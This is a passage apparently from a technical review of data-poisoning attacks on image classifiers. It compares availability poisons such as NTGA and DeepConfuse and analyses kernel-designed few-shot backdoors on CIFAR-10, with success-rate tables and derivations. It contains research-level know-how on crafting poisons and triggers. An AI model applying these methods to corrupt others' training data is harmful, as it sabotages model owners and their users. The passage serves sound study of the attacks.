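| DeepConfuse | 40% | 85% | 99% |
| Synthetic separable | 47% | 86% | 100% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 53% | 51% | 78% |
| NTGA | 55% | 83% | 99.8% |
| Autoregressive | 58% | 80% | 49% |
| Error-maximizing | 77% | 85% | 76% |

Five poisons did more damage to the ResNet-50 than NTGA. Most are newer than NTGA, but DeepConfuse is older, and Yuan and Wu had found it weaker than NTGA. The ranking apparently depends on the victim and how it is trained. Hapuarachchi and Xiong started from a pretrained network, trained it for 30 epochs without augmentation, and used each poison at its usual strength rather than under a common bound. Error-maximizing poison was the weakest in their comparison, but in the original experiments it left ordinary victims trained from scratch with about 7% accuracy.

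Adversarial training removed nearly all of NTGA's effect, bringing accuracy close to the roughly 85% that a clean dataset gives. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also cite work in which NTGA failed against the contrastive learner SimCLR, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

### Whether the kernel explains the transfer

Hapuarachchi and Xiong suggest that the kernel itself may contribute to transfer. They point to an evasion attack by Tsilivis and Kempe that also uses the kernel and transfers well. For NTGA, however, the shortcut explanation may be enough, because a linear model perfectly fitted its kernel-based noise in the separability test by Yu and colleagues.

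Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that when Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed the linear patterns from NTGA's images, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 41% to 82%. Linear patterns therefore caused most of the damage on CIFAR-10. Linear patterns may not explain the results on handwritten digits, where some victims scored well below the 10% expected from guessing, probably because those models had linked real features to the wrong labels.

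If poisoning works through a simple shortcut, successful transfer is little evidence that the kernel describes deep networks well. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues describe the kernel as frozen in the infinite-width limit. It therefore leaves out *feature learning*, in which a finite network becomes more sensitive to useful patterns as it trains.

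The earlier network for cats and dogs, which gives content $c$ and noise $n$ the score $abc+vn$, shows why this omission might not matter for a shortcut. With the same starting weights as before, its kernel is

$$k=(a^2+b^2)\,cc'+nn'=0.0125\,cc'+nn'.$$

On clean images, the coefficient of $cc'$ grows from 0.0125 to 2 as the network learns to use the content. A surrogate with the coefficient fixed at 0.0125 takes about 20 times as long as the network to fit 63% of the labels, so it approximates this victim poorly. On poisoned images, $a$ and $b$ hardly change, and the fixed-kernel surrogate predicts a final content weight of −0.002, which matches the full network's. In this example, the surrogate is accurate for the poisoned victim because the shortcut prevents feature learning.

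### Kernel-designed backdoors

A backdoor built from only a few images is a harder test of a kernel surrogate. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) trained a wide ResNet to distinguish trucks from deer in CIFAR-10. The trigger was a faint stripe pattern meant to make the victim classify a truck as a deer. The attacker added a few altered images labelled "deer", but many visibly showed trucks, so this was not a clean-label attack.

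The surrogate is the kernel of a finite network after it has trained on clean data. The attacker uses this kernel to select promising images with the trigger and then optimises their pixels. The table compares this attack with one that adds the trigger to randomly chosen truck images.

| Poisons added | Optimised, success on the kernel model | Optimised, success on the network | Random, success on the network |
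| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 93% | 35% | 8% |
| 10 | 95% | 72% | 21% |
| 30 | 96% | 91% | 50% |

Thirty optimised images worked about as well as 300 random ones. But the kernel model greatly overstated the success of the smallest attacks.

Part of the reason may be how the optimised poisons work. Let $r_p$ and $r_a$ be the parts of the poison's and the triggered test image's kernel features that the clean data leave undetermined. If the clean model gives the poison a score of −1 and the poison's label is 1, fitting it changes the test image's score by

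$$2\,\frac{r_p^{\top}r_a}{\lVert r_p\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose that $r_a$ has length 1 and the cosine between $r_a$ and $r_p$ is 0.5. If $r_p$ also has length 1, the test score rises from −1 to 0. If $r_p$ has length 0.5, the score rises to 1 and the attack succeeds. A fainter trigger in the training image can therefore make the backdoor stronger, and the optimised poisons did have fainter triggers when fewer poisons were used. But halving the length of $r_p$ also makes the network fit this part of the poison about four times more slowly. Hayase and Oh's formula leaves out this delay because it assumes infinite training time. They did not test whether the delay explains the gap between kernel and network, which they call an open problem.

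They also tested other kernels, which compares surrogates in a more controlled way than Yuan and Wu did. With ten poisons, the trained network's kernel gave a 72% success rate, the infinite-width kernel 23%, and the kernel of an untrained network 11%. Random poisons succeeded 21% of the time, so those designed with the infinite-width kernel were hardly better. All the designs worked well on their own kernel models, so the failure came in the transfer to the real network. Kernels taken later in training also gave better results than earlier ones. This is good evidence that feature learning matters when a few images have to change the victim in a precise way, even if a poison that covers the whole training set can work without modelling it.

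The infinite-width kernel might have done better with a finite training time $t$, since infinite $t$ also made Yuan and Wu's attack much weaker. But the trained network's kernel reached 72% even with infinite $t$.

Hayase and Oh's attacker knew the victim's architecture, so these results do not show whether a trained network's kernel would work against other architectures. The attacker often needed only part of the data. In a test with ten poisons, success fell from 96% to 73% when the attacker had only a quarter of the data. The main results give 72%, not 96%, for the same number of poisons, and the paper does not explain the difference, so only the decline within that test is informative.
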